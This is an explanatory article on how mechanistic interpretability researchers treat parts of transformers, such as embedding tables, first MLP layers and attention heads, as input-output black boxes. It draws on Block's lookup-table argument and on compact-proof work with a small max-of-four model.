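# Treating parts of a neural network as black boxes in mechanistic interpretability

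## What it means to leave a component unopened

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, so the people who build a network do not choose the steps it follows and usually do not know them. Researchers try to recover those steps from the weights and from the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network produces on its way to an answer.

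Mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely explain every part of a network. They often black-box a component, which means describing it only by its inputs and outputs, without saying how it computes the outputs from the inputs. They then build the rest of the explanation around it. This is a little odd in a field whose purpose is to look inside networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input–output pairs alone, and contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which examines internal computations. Researchers who black-box a component apply the behavioural method to that component and the mechanistic method to the parts around it.

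### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments that it processes as single units. The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, often has 50,000 entries or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary that it comes next.

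The first component is the embedding table, which holds a vector, or row of numbers, for each token. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. At each token position, it starts the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The addition makes a component's boundary easy to define, because one vector goes in and another comes out and is added to the stream.

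Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, and the better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector the head copies across. The other part, the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. In its standard form it computes

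W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the incoming vector. The matrix W₁ spreads h over a wide row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The function σ acts on each neuron by itself, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original size. The b terms are constants.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge to illustrate the different roles of attention heads and MLP layers. Once an attention head has brought information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", an MLP layer can combine the two and strengthen a signal for the landmark. So although an MLP layer works on one position at a time, the vector it receives may already contain information about many other tokens.

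MLP layers have been hard to analyze from the start. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they studied, partly because they had "much less success" understanding these layers, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

### What a component represents and how it computes it

Suppose the vector at "Bridge" does contain a signal for the landmark. What form the signal takes and what else the vector encodes are questions about representation, the way a network's activations encode a property of the input. One can also ask which neurons, with which weights, produced the signal from "Golden Gate" and "Bridge". That is a question about mechanism, the steps by which the weights turn a component's input into its output. A black-box description can answer the questions about representation in great detail without explaining the mechanism.

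A feature is a property that the network represents, and researchers often find that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This lets researchers train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to read a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs that weren't in its training data, the activations contain that property in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required.

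Researchers use ablation to find out what the network depends on. They replace a component's output with zero, an average, or its value from another input, and see what changes. A large change shows that the component matters, but not what it does. Even the size of the change can mislead. Hu and colleagues compare this problem to one in songbirds, where briefly silencing a brain region immediately stops a zebra finch's song, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. In transformers, too, later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies across inputs.

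If each neuron had one recognisable function, opening an MLP layer would only require reading a list of its neurons. The usual explanation for why they don't is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in very small networks by giving a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap, which caused some interference between them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with several unrelated functions can arise without it. If it does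 hold there, a property that is easy to read from a layer's output can still be produced jointly by thousands of neurons that all have other functions, which is a large part of why researchers are tempted to leave the layer unopened.

### Boundary, domain, description

To black-box a component is to claim that a description of its outputs holds over a particular set of inputs, called the input domain. The researcher chooses the component's boundary, which may enclose a single table or several layers together. In symbols, a description g fits a component C on a domain D when g(x) matches C(x), closely enough for the purpose, for every x in D.

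The boundary, the range of inputs and the description can each be wrong while the others are sound. If three layers do a job together and the boundary includes only one, the outputs may look like meaningless fragments. A description that fits every personal name may be wrong for ordinary prose. The description can be a complete table of outputs, a second network trained to imitate the component, or a summary such as "the output encodes the sport that this athlete plays". A Google DeepMind team recommended treating the layers that recall such facts in this way. A summary is the easiest to use but also the easiest to get wrong, because it leaves out whatever else the output contains.

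A good match between g and C shows at most that g is behaviourally faithful. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of data. A black-box description can have perfect behavioural faithfulness, but its explanatory faithfulness can't be tested because it has no intermediate steps to compare.

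### Counting the inputs

How useful a black-box description can be depends heavily on the size of D. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token inputs, 2.5 billion two-token inputs, 125 trillion three-token inputs, and about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs.

The most direct way to fill in the description is to run the component on every input in its domain and record the outputs, which is called enumeration. A computer that processed a million strings a second would finish the pairs of tokens in about 42 minutes and the triples in about four years. Strings of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence, would take about 3 × 10³³ years. Even where enumeration is possible, it takes computation, and researchers have measured how much on a small network that finds the largest of four numbers.

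A component in the middle of a network receives vectors, and there are too many possible vectors to list. But a finite set of input strings sends only a finite set of vectors into the component, so listing the strings is enough. There are three ways the set of strings can become small enough to list.

The architecture may limit what information reaches a component. Elhage and colleagues (2021) begin with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding table and a matrix that turns the embedding into scores for the next token. No path carries information from earlier tokens, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A grid of 50,000 by 50,000 scores captures its entire behaviour, and the architecture guarantees that the grid is correct for any input text.

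A researcher can also limit the inputs by choosing a narrow task, such as one that covers only the names of known athletes or sums of two small numbers, and then list those inputs. The same layers still process inputs outside the task, and the list doesn't show what they do with them.

Distant context may turn out not to matter. An early layer can in principle receive information from far back in the text, but if replacing the earlier text hardly changes the layer's output, the last two or three tokens nearly determine it. This finding is only as reliable as the sample of texts used to test it, and there may be exceptions outside that sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so a researcher who wants to list the layer's output for each one will usually need to restrict the task as well.

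### A table of everything

Unless black-boxing is limited in some way, it succeeds trivially. Any language model with a maximum text length computes a finite function that maps each possible string to one set of next-token probabilities. A table of all strings and their probabilities would therefore describe the model without error.

The philosopher Ned Block built an argument on a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party's remarks all make sense. The list would be enormous but finite. When a judge types sentence A, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, the machine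 searches for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would pass for a person, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays belongs to the programmers who wrote its lines.

Block also calculated that the list would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of around 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred. He didn't see the size as a problem, because a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence.

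To store the ten-token table, a model with a hundred billion weights would have to fit about 10³⁶ entries into each weight. It therefore cannot be storing the strings one by one, and must compute its outputs using steps that it reuses across many strings. An explanation would describe those steps, but the table omits them. The same table fits both Block's machine and the network if their outputs agree, so it cannot explain how either of them works.

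Block considered repairing the behavioral definition of intelligence by counting a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that averting such an explosion is the task of intelligence. Block answered that this repair abandons a purely behavioral definition, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. Similarly, in interpretability, saying that a network does something with a hundred billion weights goes beyond describing its inputs and outputs.

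*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is about what intelligence is, whereas interpretability requires only the weaker premise that two systems can agree in every output and work differently. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply this premise to networks that researchers train as readable substitutes for parts of a model. If two mechanisms always give the same output in tests, they count as equally faithful when judged by their outputs, even when the readable parts of the substitute correspond to nothing in the original.

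A table can describe a component that isn't itself a lookup table. In the strict sense, a lookup table assigns an output to each input separately, with no rule connecting the entries. A child doing long multiplication gets the same products as a printed multiplication table, but calculates them instead of looking them up.

### Black boxes as placeholders

Philosophers of science have met the same problem in biology and neuroscience. Many of them hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows this literature in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver with bringing together the ideas behind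 this "new mechanist" view. New mechanists are critical of what Franklin Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls global models, which state only that a system given certain inputs will produce certain outputs.

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear but does not explain why they move. Craver argues that explanation has practical value because someone who knows the mechanism can say what would happen under changed conditions, while someone who knows only the regularity may not notice that the conditions have changed. In an experiment by Daniel Povinelli, chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept following this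 rule after Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless.

A black box can also be one part of a larger explanation. Craver places explanations on a scale from sketches with gaps to ideally complete descriptions, which almost nobody achieves and which would be too unwieldy to use. An acknowledged gap does no harm as a placeholder for later work, but what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", cause trouble when they cover a gap and people forget that it is there. Opening a black box can also reveal more of them, because mechanisms can be nested inside other mechanisms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a neuron's firing, which one account treats as a simple event and another explains by the opening and closing of ion channels. How many levels to open depends on what the explanation is for.

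"Look up" is one of the most common placeholder terms in interpretability research. A researcher who writes that a layer looks up a fact may mean only that nobody has yet worked out how the layer produces it. The phrase can also mean that the layer stores memorised entries with no rule connecting them, so that opening it would reveal only a list. This second meaning is a stronger claim because it describes what is inside the layer, and a record of inputs and outputs, however long, is not enough to establish it.

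## The embedding table and the first layer: one entry per vocabulary token

Researchers are content to treat the embedding table as a black box because it is strictly a lookup table. In the small version of GPT-2, an open language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. When the model processes a token, it copies the 768 numbers in that token's row. Nothing else happens between the table's input and output, so a list of the rows fully describes both what the table does and how it does it.

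The rows have plenty of structure. GPT-2 treats a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the same letters without the space, and embeddings can encode that difference as a feature, along with others such as positive sentiment. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that the numbers in a rare token's vector vary more than those in a common token's, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between frequency and variance. Later layers can use these regularities, but the lookup doesn't, so someone who wants to understand the embeddings can study what the rows represent and safely ignore how the model retrieves them.

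GPT-2 also adds a position vector from a second table, which has one row for each of the 1,024 positions in its context window. This gives about 51 million combinations of token and position, still few enough to list.

### The first MLP layer in Pythia

Unlike the embedding table, the first MLP layer performs a computation. In most transformers, the attention heads of a layer add their output to the residual stream before the MLP layer reads it, so even the first MLP layer can receive information from earlier tokens. In Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel. Both read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer, and the model adds their outputs to it afterwards. At the start of the first layer, the stream holds only the current token's embedding, so the first MLP receives one of about 50,000 possible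 vectors, regardless of the rest of the text.

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that one could therefore replace this MLP with a second embedding table without changing the model's outputs. They used this to simplify a circuit that recalls athletes' sports. Building the table takes one run of the layer per token, and the architecture guarantees that the table is correct for any text, as it does for a transformer with no layers.

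The table still doesn't explain how the first layer computes its entries. In Pythia 2.8B, the version the team studied, the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so the table would hold about 130 million numbers. The layer has only about 52 million weights, so tokens must share weights in a way the table doesn't show.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. To make the models easy to interpret, they forced most of the weights to zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. They could then explain how two neurons in the first MLP layer help the model close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron has a positive value for both kinds of opening quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head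 in layer 10 then uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to choose the closing one.

A table of that layer's outputs would show that the two quote tokens agree in one respect and differ in another, while the weights show the few connections responsible. The two neurons and the two channels of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. So a first MLP layer can contain short rules that apply across tokens. It is doubtful that anyone could read such rules out of an ordinary model, since Gao and colleagues found that circuits for the same tasks were roughly 16 times larger in a dense model with similar overall performance.

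*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) also gives evidence about what the second table is for. Chang and Bergen searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of weights that could predict the next token from the current token alone. They froze each model and trained a mask that kept some weights and set the others to zero, leaving the embeddings untouched. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights were enough to closely imitate a true bigram model, and the errors of the two had a correlation of 0.959. The first MLP layer held more of these weights than any other layer. In the full models, the first layer also sharply rotated the activations away from the embedding of the current token and towards the prediction of the next one.

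This suggests that the first table identifies a token and the second largely encodes what tends to follow it. However, Chang and Bergen found the same concentration of weights in the first MLP layer of untrained models with random weights, although those subnetworks made worse predictions. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the architecture and the search procedure, so the location of the weights is weaker evidence than it looks.

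### GPT-2's effective embedding

In GPT-2, the attention heads in each layer run before the MLP, so the first MLP layer receives the token's embedding, its position vector and any information the first layer's twelve heads have moved from earlier tokens. Researchers still often treat the MLP's output as a function of the current token alone.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this practice to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They explained the circuit in terms of attention heads and treated the MLP layers as black boxes. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm. To check whether certain late heads copy names, they took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's weights, and looked at which next tokens the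 result favoured. For three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Following this practice, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines a token's "effective embedding" as the output of the first MLP layer with the attention heads before it ablated, so that no other token can influence the result. A researcher can list the effective embeddings by running each of the 50,257 token embeddings through the MLP layer, skipping the heads, and storing the 768 numbers it outputs.

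They used this output in place of the original embedding because GPT-2 seems to predict about as well without the original after the first MLP layer. Subtracting the original embedding from the stream just after that layer slightly lowered the model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, from 3.047 to 3.044 on 3,000 long documents. This test shows that the MLP's output can replace the embedding, but not that the output depends only on the current token, because the attention heads were running normally.

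A likely reason for the takeover is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score candidates for the next token. With no layers in between, the score for "Obama" after "Barack" would be the dot product of their vectors, and "Barack" after "Obama" would get the same score. The model would also tend to predict that each token repeats. To make accurate predictions, something early in the model has to turn a token's vector into a different one.

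McDougall and colleagues used the list to study a single attention head in layer 10. They argued that the head mainly lowers the score of a word that has already appeared and that earlier layers predict will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and the head reduces its score, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers calculated the effect of the head attending to each token in the vocabulary in turn. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell the most. They also calculated the head's attention score between a prediction of each token and the effective embedding of every token. The matching token had the highest score in 95.72% of cases.

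The first result held fairly well in real text. When the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.24% of the time. Many of the exceptions in the vocabulary-wide calculation were function words such as "of" and "the". The attention result is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledged, the head's inputs in real text differ from the clean vectors used in the calculation.

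### Attention heads as grids of token pairs

These calculations extend a method that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models with one layer of attention heads and no MLP layers. In such a model each head acts directly on token embeddings. If layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and position are left aside, two formulas describe it:

attention(a, b) = E(a)ᵀ W_QK E(b)

effect(b, c) = U(c)ᵀ W_OV E(b)

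Here a is the current token, b is an earlier token and c is a candidate for the next token. E gives a token's embedding, and U gives the vector that the model uses to score a token as a prediction. W_QK combines the head's query and key weights, and W_OV combines its value and output weights. Calculating the first formula for every pair of tokens gives a grid of how strongly each token attends to each other token. The second formula gives a grid of which next tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given earlier token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each grid has 2.5 billion entries.

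It isn't obvious that a table of this size explains anything. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had revealed the model to be "a compressed Chinese room" and were left with "a giant pile of cards". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. In their view, people can understand a one-layer model the way they understand a large database. They know how it answers a query, but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

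The grids explain some things that a record of inputs and outputs would not. If one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in". This is because the first grid links "keep" with "in" and "at", the second links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither has an entry for all three tokens. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models. A complete list of three-token sequences would include the error but wouldn't show that it was unavoidable.

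The grids lack a summary, but a short one may exist, because a head in GPT-2 small has only about 200,000 weights of its own, and both grids can be computed from these and the shared embeddings. Elhage and colleagues tried summarizing each effect grid by its eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a head makes the tokens it attends to more likely. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. The researchers warned that the measure describes an average, and that a head whose grid has only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

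In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) searched the effect grids of much larger models, up to Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. Llama's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, so a single grid has about 17 billion entries. The researchers compiled lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals, instead of reading every entry. They credited a head with a relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the second token had one of the highest scores in the first token's row.

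They then compared the grids with what the heads did when the model ran, and found that the grids predicted the heads' behavior well for some relations and poorly for others. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, the two measures correlated at 0.85 for countries and capitals, whether or not the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word and 0.36 when it could also attend to the context. In a separate test, switching off the heads that scored highest for capitals cut accuracy on capital-city questions from 97% to zero, while switching off random heads left it at 95%.

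Searching with a list of relations can find only the relations on the list, so Elhelo and Geva also picked out the tokens on which each head acts most strongly and had GPT-4o describe the pattern. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B.

### Context in GPT-2's first layer

The effective embedding leaves out the first layer's attention heads. Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-2's weights to work out what those heads attend to. Each input is a token vector plus a position vector, so the attention score between two tokens splits into six terms. One term compares the tokens regardless of their positions. The researchers calculated this term for a given current token against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", head 7 gave its highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the highest were " Peter", " Jesse"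 and " Michael". The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens.

When "iens" follows " sap", the first MLP layer can receive information about both pieces of the word, but a table of effective embeddings has the same entry for "iens" in "sapiens" and "Aliens".

Head 1 gives its highest scores to earlier copies of the current token. Kamoda and colleagues found that in ordinary text it attends mostly to the current position, so its output still depends mainly on the current token, and one entry per token is still a reasonable approximation. The approximation is inadequate when a token repeats. In the task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that duplicate-token heads, together with another group that responds to repetition, pass on the position of the first "John". Altering this position signal did at least 88% as much damage as altering the later heads that receive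 it. Changing the name but keeping the position did less than 8% as much damage. A table indexed by token can't contain this signal, because "John" has the same entry at both positions.

Six of the twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer spread their attention over roughly the previous 50 tokens, with less weight on more distant ones. The resulting average contains enough information about the kind of text for some neurons in the first MLP layer to respond to religious writing, or to British rather than American contexts.

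Even so, the current token accounts for a surprising amount of the activations much deeper in the model. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, came to this through sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They estimated that between 35% and 45% of the features in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small mainly reproduced common single tokens. To free the dictionary for other things, they gave the autoencoder a lookup table with one vector per token:

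reconstruction = active features + constant + table(current token)

Each table entry starts as the model's activation for that token when only the start-of-text marker precedes it, and training then adjusts the entry. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table reconstructed activations as accurately as those without it, while using about 25% fewer active features.

The table also helped in preliminary runs on the larger Pythia 1.4B, but less in later layers. Replacing activations with an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 7.6% at layer 12 and 15.5% at layer 20. With the table, the increases were 4.5% and 12.1%, which are smaller by about two-fifths at layer 12 and just over one-fifth at layer 20.

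Dooms and Wilhelm also compared activations from full prompts with the activations each vocabulary token produces on its own. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's last token or a near-identical one. This was true at every layer, and even for Gemma 2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. In most of the remaining cases, context had moved the activation closer to another token's vector.

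Used this way, the table describes only the part of an activation that doesn't depend on context, and the features have to account for the rest. In a small blind test, 20 features from each autoencoder were rated on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Adding the table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0 for one autoencoder design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another.

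## The largest of four numbers: what a black-box description costs

Nobody can list every input to a language model, so it is hard to tell how much work an explanation saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures the saving on a transformer with few enough possible inputs to list them all. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Each number is one of the 64 tokens in its vocabulary. The model uses vectors of 32 numbers and has a single attention head and no MLP layer. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. On average, the versions got 99.92% of all sequences right.

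For each model, the researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. Each proof combines a general argument with a computation. The argument shows that a certain program never returns more than a model's true accuracy, whatever the weights, and the computation runs that program on one model. Since the argument is short, the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A good proof is short and gives a bound close to the true accuracy. A program that always returns zero gives a valid and extremely short proof, but its bound is useless.

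### Running every sequence

The brute-force proof treats the whole model as a black box. It runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and counts the correct answers, so its bound is exact. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input is a formal proof of the network's output, though usually not a concise or illuminating explanation. The brute-force proof consists of nearly 17 million such records, one for each sequence.

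Running the model on every sequence of four numbers takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. With a vocabulary of v tokens, sequences of k numbers and vectors of size d, the number of operations grows as v^(k+1)kd, because there are v^k sequences and the operations needed for each grow as vkd. Sequences of five numbers would take about 2⁵⁴ operations, ten would take 2⁸⁶, and twenty would take 2¹⁴⁸, which is roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because those were the longest they could feasibly enumerate.

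### Replacing one large table with five small ones

To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the model gets its answers. They calculated grids of token pairs, as Elhage and colleagues had done for other one-layer models. The attention grid shows that the head attends more to larger numbers. Each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence, where the model gives its answer. The copying grid shows that the head then raises the score of whatever number it attends to. This fails for numbers below about 7, but the failure matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. A direct path also carries the last number past the head, but it has little effect on the answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters either, since average accuracy was still 99.93% when the researchers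 removed position from the attention scores.

The "cubic" proof starts by computing five tables from the weights. Three are 64-by-64 grids for attention, copying and the direct path, and two small ones cover the effects of position. The proof then uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, Gross and colleagues proved that if the model outputs 50 when 10 fills both of the first two places, and also when 20 fills both, it must output 50 for the original sequence. This took some work to prove, because replacing a number changes the weights in the average as well as the values. Each check assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, so the proof covers every order.

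A few checks can therefore cover many sequences. For example, 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences end in 30, contain 50 once, and have two other numbers below 50. They need only 50 checks, one for each possible repeated number. If only 40 checks succeed, the proof counts 3 × 40² = 4,800 answers as correct and the rest as errors.

The proof considers every combination of a largest number, a last number and one other number, so the number of operations grows as v³k², and the sequence length is no longer in the exponent. For four numbers, the proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, around four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The brute-force count shows that the models' actual accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher. The guarantee is lower because the proof assumes the worst about order and position. For twenty numbers, the proof still guarantees 88.4% and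 runs in under two minutes.

The cubic proof uses little of what the researchers had learned. It relies on the model's division into paths, but it goes through each table entry by entry. It would work the same way if the attention grid had no visible pattern.

### Using the pattern inside the tables

A still shorter proof can't go through every combination of three numbers. Attention falls off so quickly that a number far below the largest has almost no influence, and its exact value matters little. The "sub-cubic" proofs therefore use a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and treat all numbers at least that far below the largest as if they were the most harmful of the group. When another number falls inside the gap, the proof counts the sequence as an error. In the model the researchers examined most closely, this rule counted about 6.9% of sequences as errors.

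These proofs also put bounds on different parts of the calculation separately. Suppose a score is the sum f(x, y) + g(y, z). It is quick to find the lowest value of f and the lowest value of g and add them, but the two minimums may use different values of y, which no real input could do. If g depends mostly on y, one can average it over z, move that average into the first term, and minimise again:

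min [f(x, y) + average of g over z] + min [g(y, z) − average of g over z]

The second term is now small, so treating it separately loses little. This rearrangement raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. It helps only when a table varies much more in one direction than in another. The researchers knew that these tables did because they had studied them.

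The attention grid is even more structured, because it is close to rank one. In a rank-one grid, every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 128 numbers can replace 4,096. Gross and colleagues split the grid into rank-one pieces and found that the largest was about 620 times the size of the next. A proof can calculate with the largest piece exactly and bound the rest.

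Their main results, averaged over the 151 models, were as follows. The operations and unexplained dimensions are rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
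| Low-rank attention, cheapest error bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The low-rank proofs use fewer operations for the attention part but don't save any overall, because they still multiply out the full copying grid, which keeps the v²d term in the total.

### Whether shorter proofs need more understanding

The last column of the table gives unexplained dimensionality, the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of values needed to describe the model completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure are true. Each black box adds the number of entries in its table. Brute force needs 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values (2³⁰). The cubic proof needs three grids of 4,096 entries and two position tables of 256, or 12,800 values. With twenty input numbers instead of four, the brute-force figure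 rises to 2¹²⁶, while the cubic figure stays near 2¹⁴.

The cubic proof greatly shrinks an enormous table, but its five tables still hold more numbers than the network, which has only 8,320 weights. Only the proofs with a low-rank attention grid have clearly fewer numbers than the network has weights.

Gross and colleagues argue that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. In their results, proof length and unexplained dimensionality tend to decrease together. This is weaker support than it looks, because both measures rise with the number of cases a proof has to enumerate, and because most of the drop occurs between the brute-force proof and the cubic proof. Neither measure varies much among the shorter proofs.

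There is better evidence in what the researchers couldn't do. They couldn't find a bound that took little compute for the copying grid, which was also the part whose low-rank structure they didn't understand. When they compared the 151 models under the same proof strategy, the proof guaranteed higher accuracy for models whose attention grids were closer to rank one. In the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy. So a simplification that is more faithful to a model gives a better bound, even when the proof is no shorter.

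Across all strategies the relationship reverses, with proofs that use more understanding giving worse bounds. The researchers attribute this to compression. A proof that replaces a grid with a simple pattern discards whatever doesn't fit the pattern, and must assume the discarded part does as much harm as possible. A low bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or only that it is short.

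There is less evidence that short proofs provide understanding. One piece of evidence is that replacing every row of the direct-path grid with the average row barely changed the bound, which implies that this path has much the same effect whatever the last number is. But the researchers had already interpreted the model by ordinary methods before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Proof length also leaves out the work of finding the proof, and the simplest way to find the best gaps takes longer than running the model on every sequence. The method looks more useful for testing explanations found in other ways, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it. The proof's length measures the explanation's simplicity, and the bound measures its accuracy.

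### Small errors that compound

The largest drop among the low-rank proofs, from 67.5% to 31.6%, comes from the remainder of the attention grid. The grid is the product of four matrices: the embeddings of the current token, the query weights, the key weights and the embeddings of the tokens being compared. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much the remainders could change the attention scores.

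In the model they studied most closely, the leftovers mattered very little. A step from one number to the next raises the raw attention score by about 7, and the leftovers change the difference between any two scores in a row by less than 1.85. But finding this out requires multiplying the four leftover matrices together, which is the computation the proof is meant to avoid. A faster method takes the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies the four factors together. This gives a limit of 43, equivalent to about six steps. An even faster method, based on the sum of the squared entries of each matrix, gives 2,732, more than six times the difference in score between 0 and 63. The best method fast enough for the last proof in the table gives 97.

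The leftovers look like random noise, and in practice their effects mostly cancel. A proof can't assume this without showing why it happens, so it has to cover the case where all the errors add together. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors, and suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem should get worse in deeper networks, which multiply more matrices. They planned to try the approach on a one-layer model with an MLP, trained on modular addition, and suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case.

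### Estimates without a guarantee

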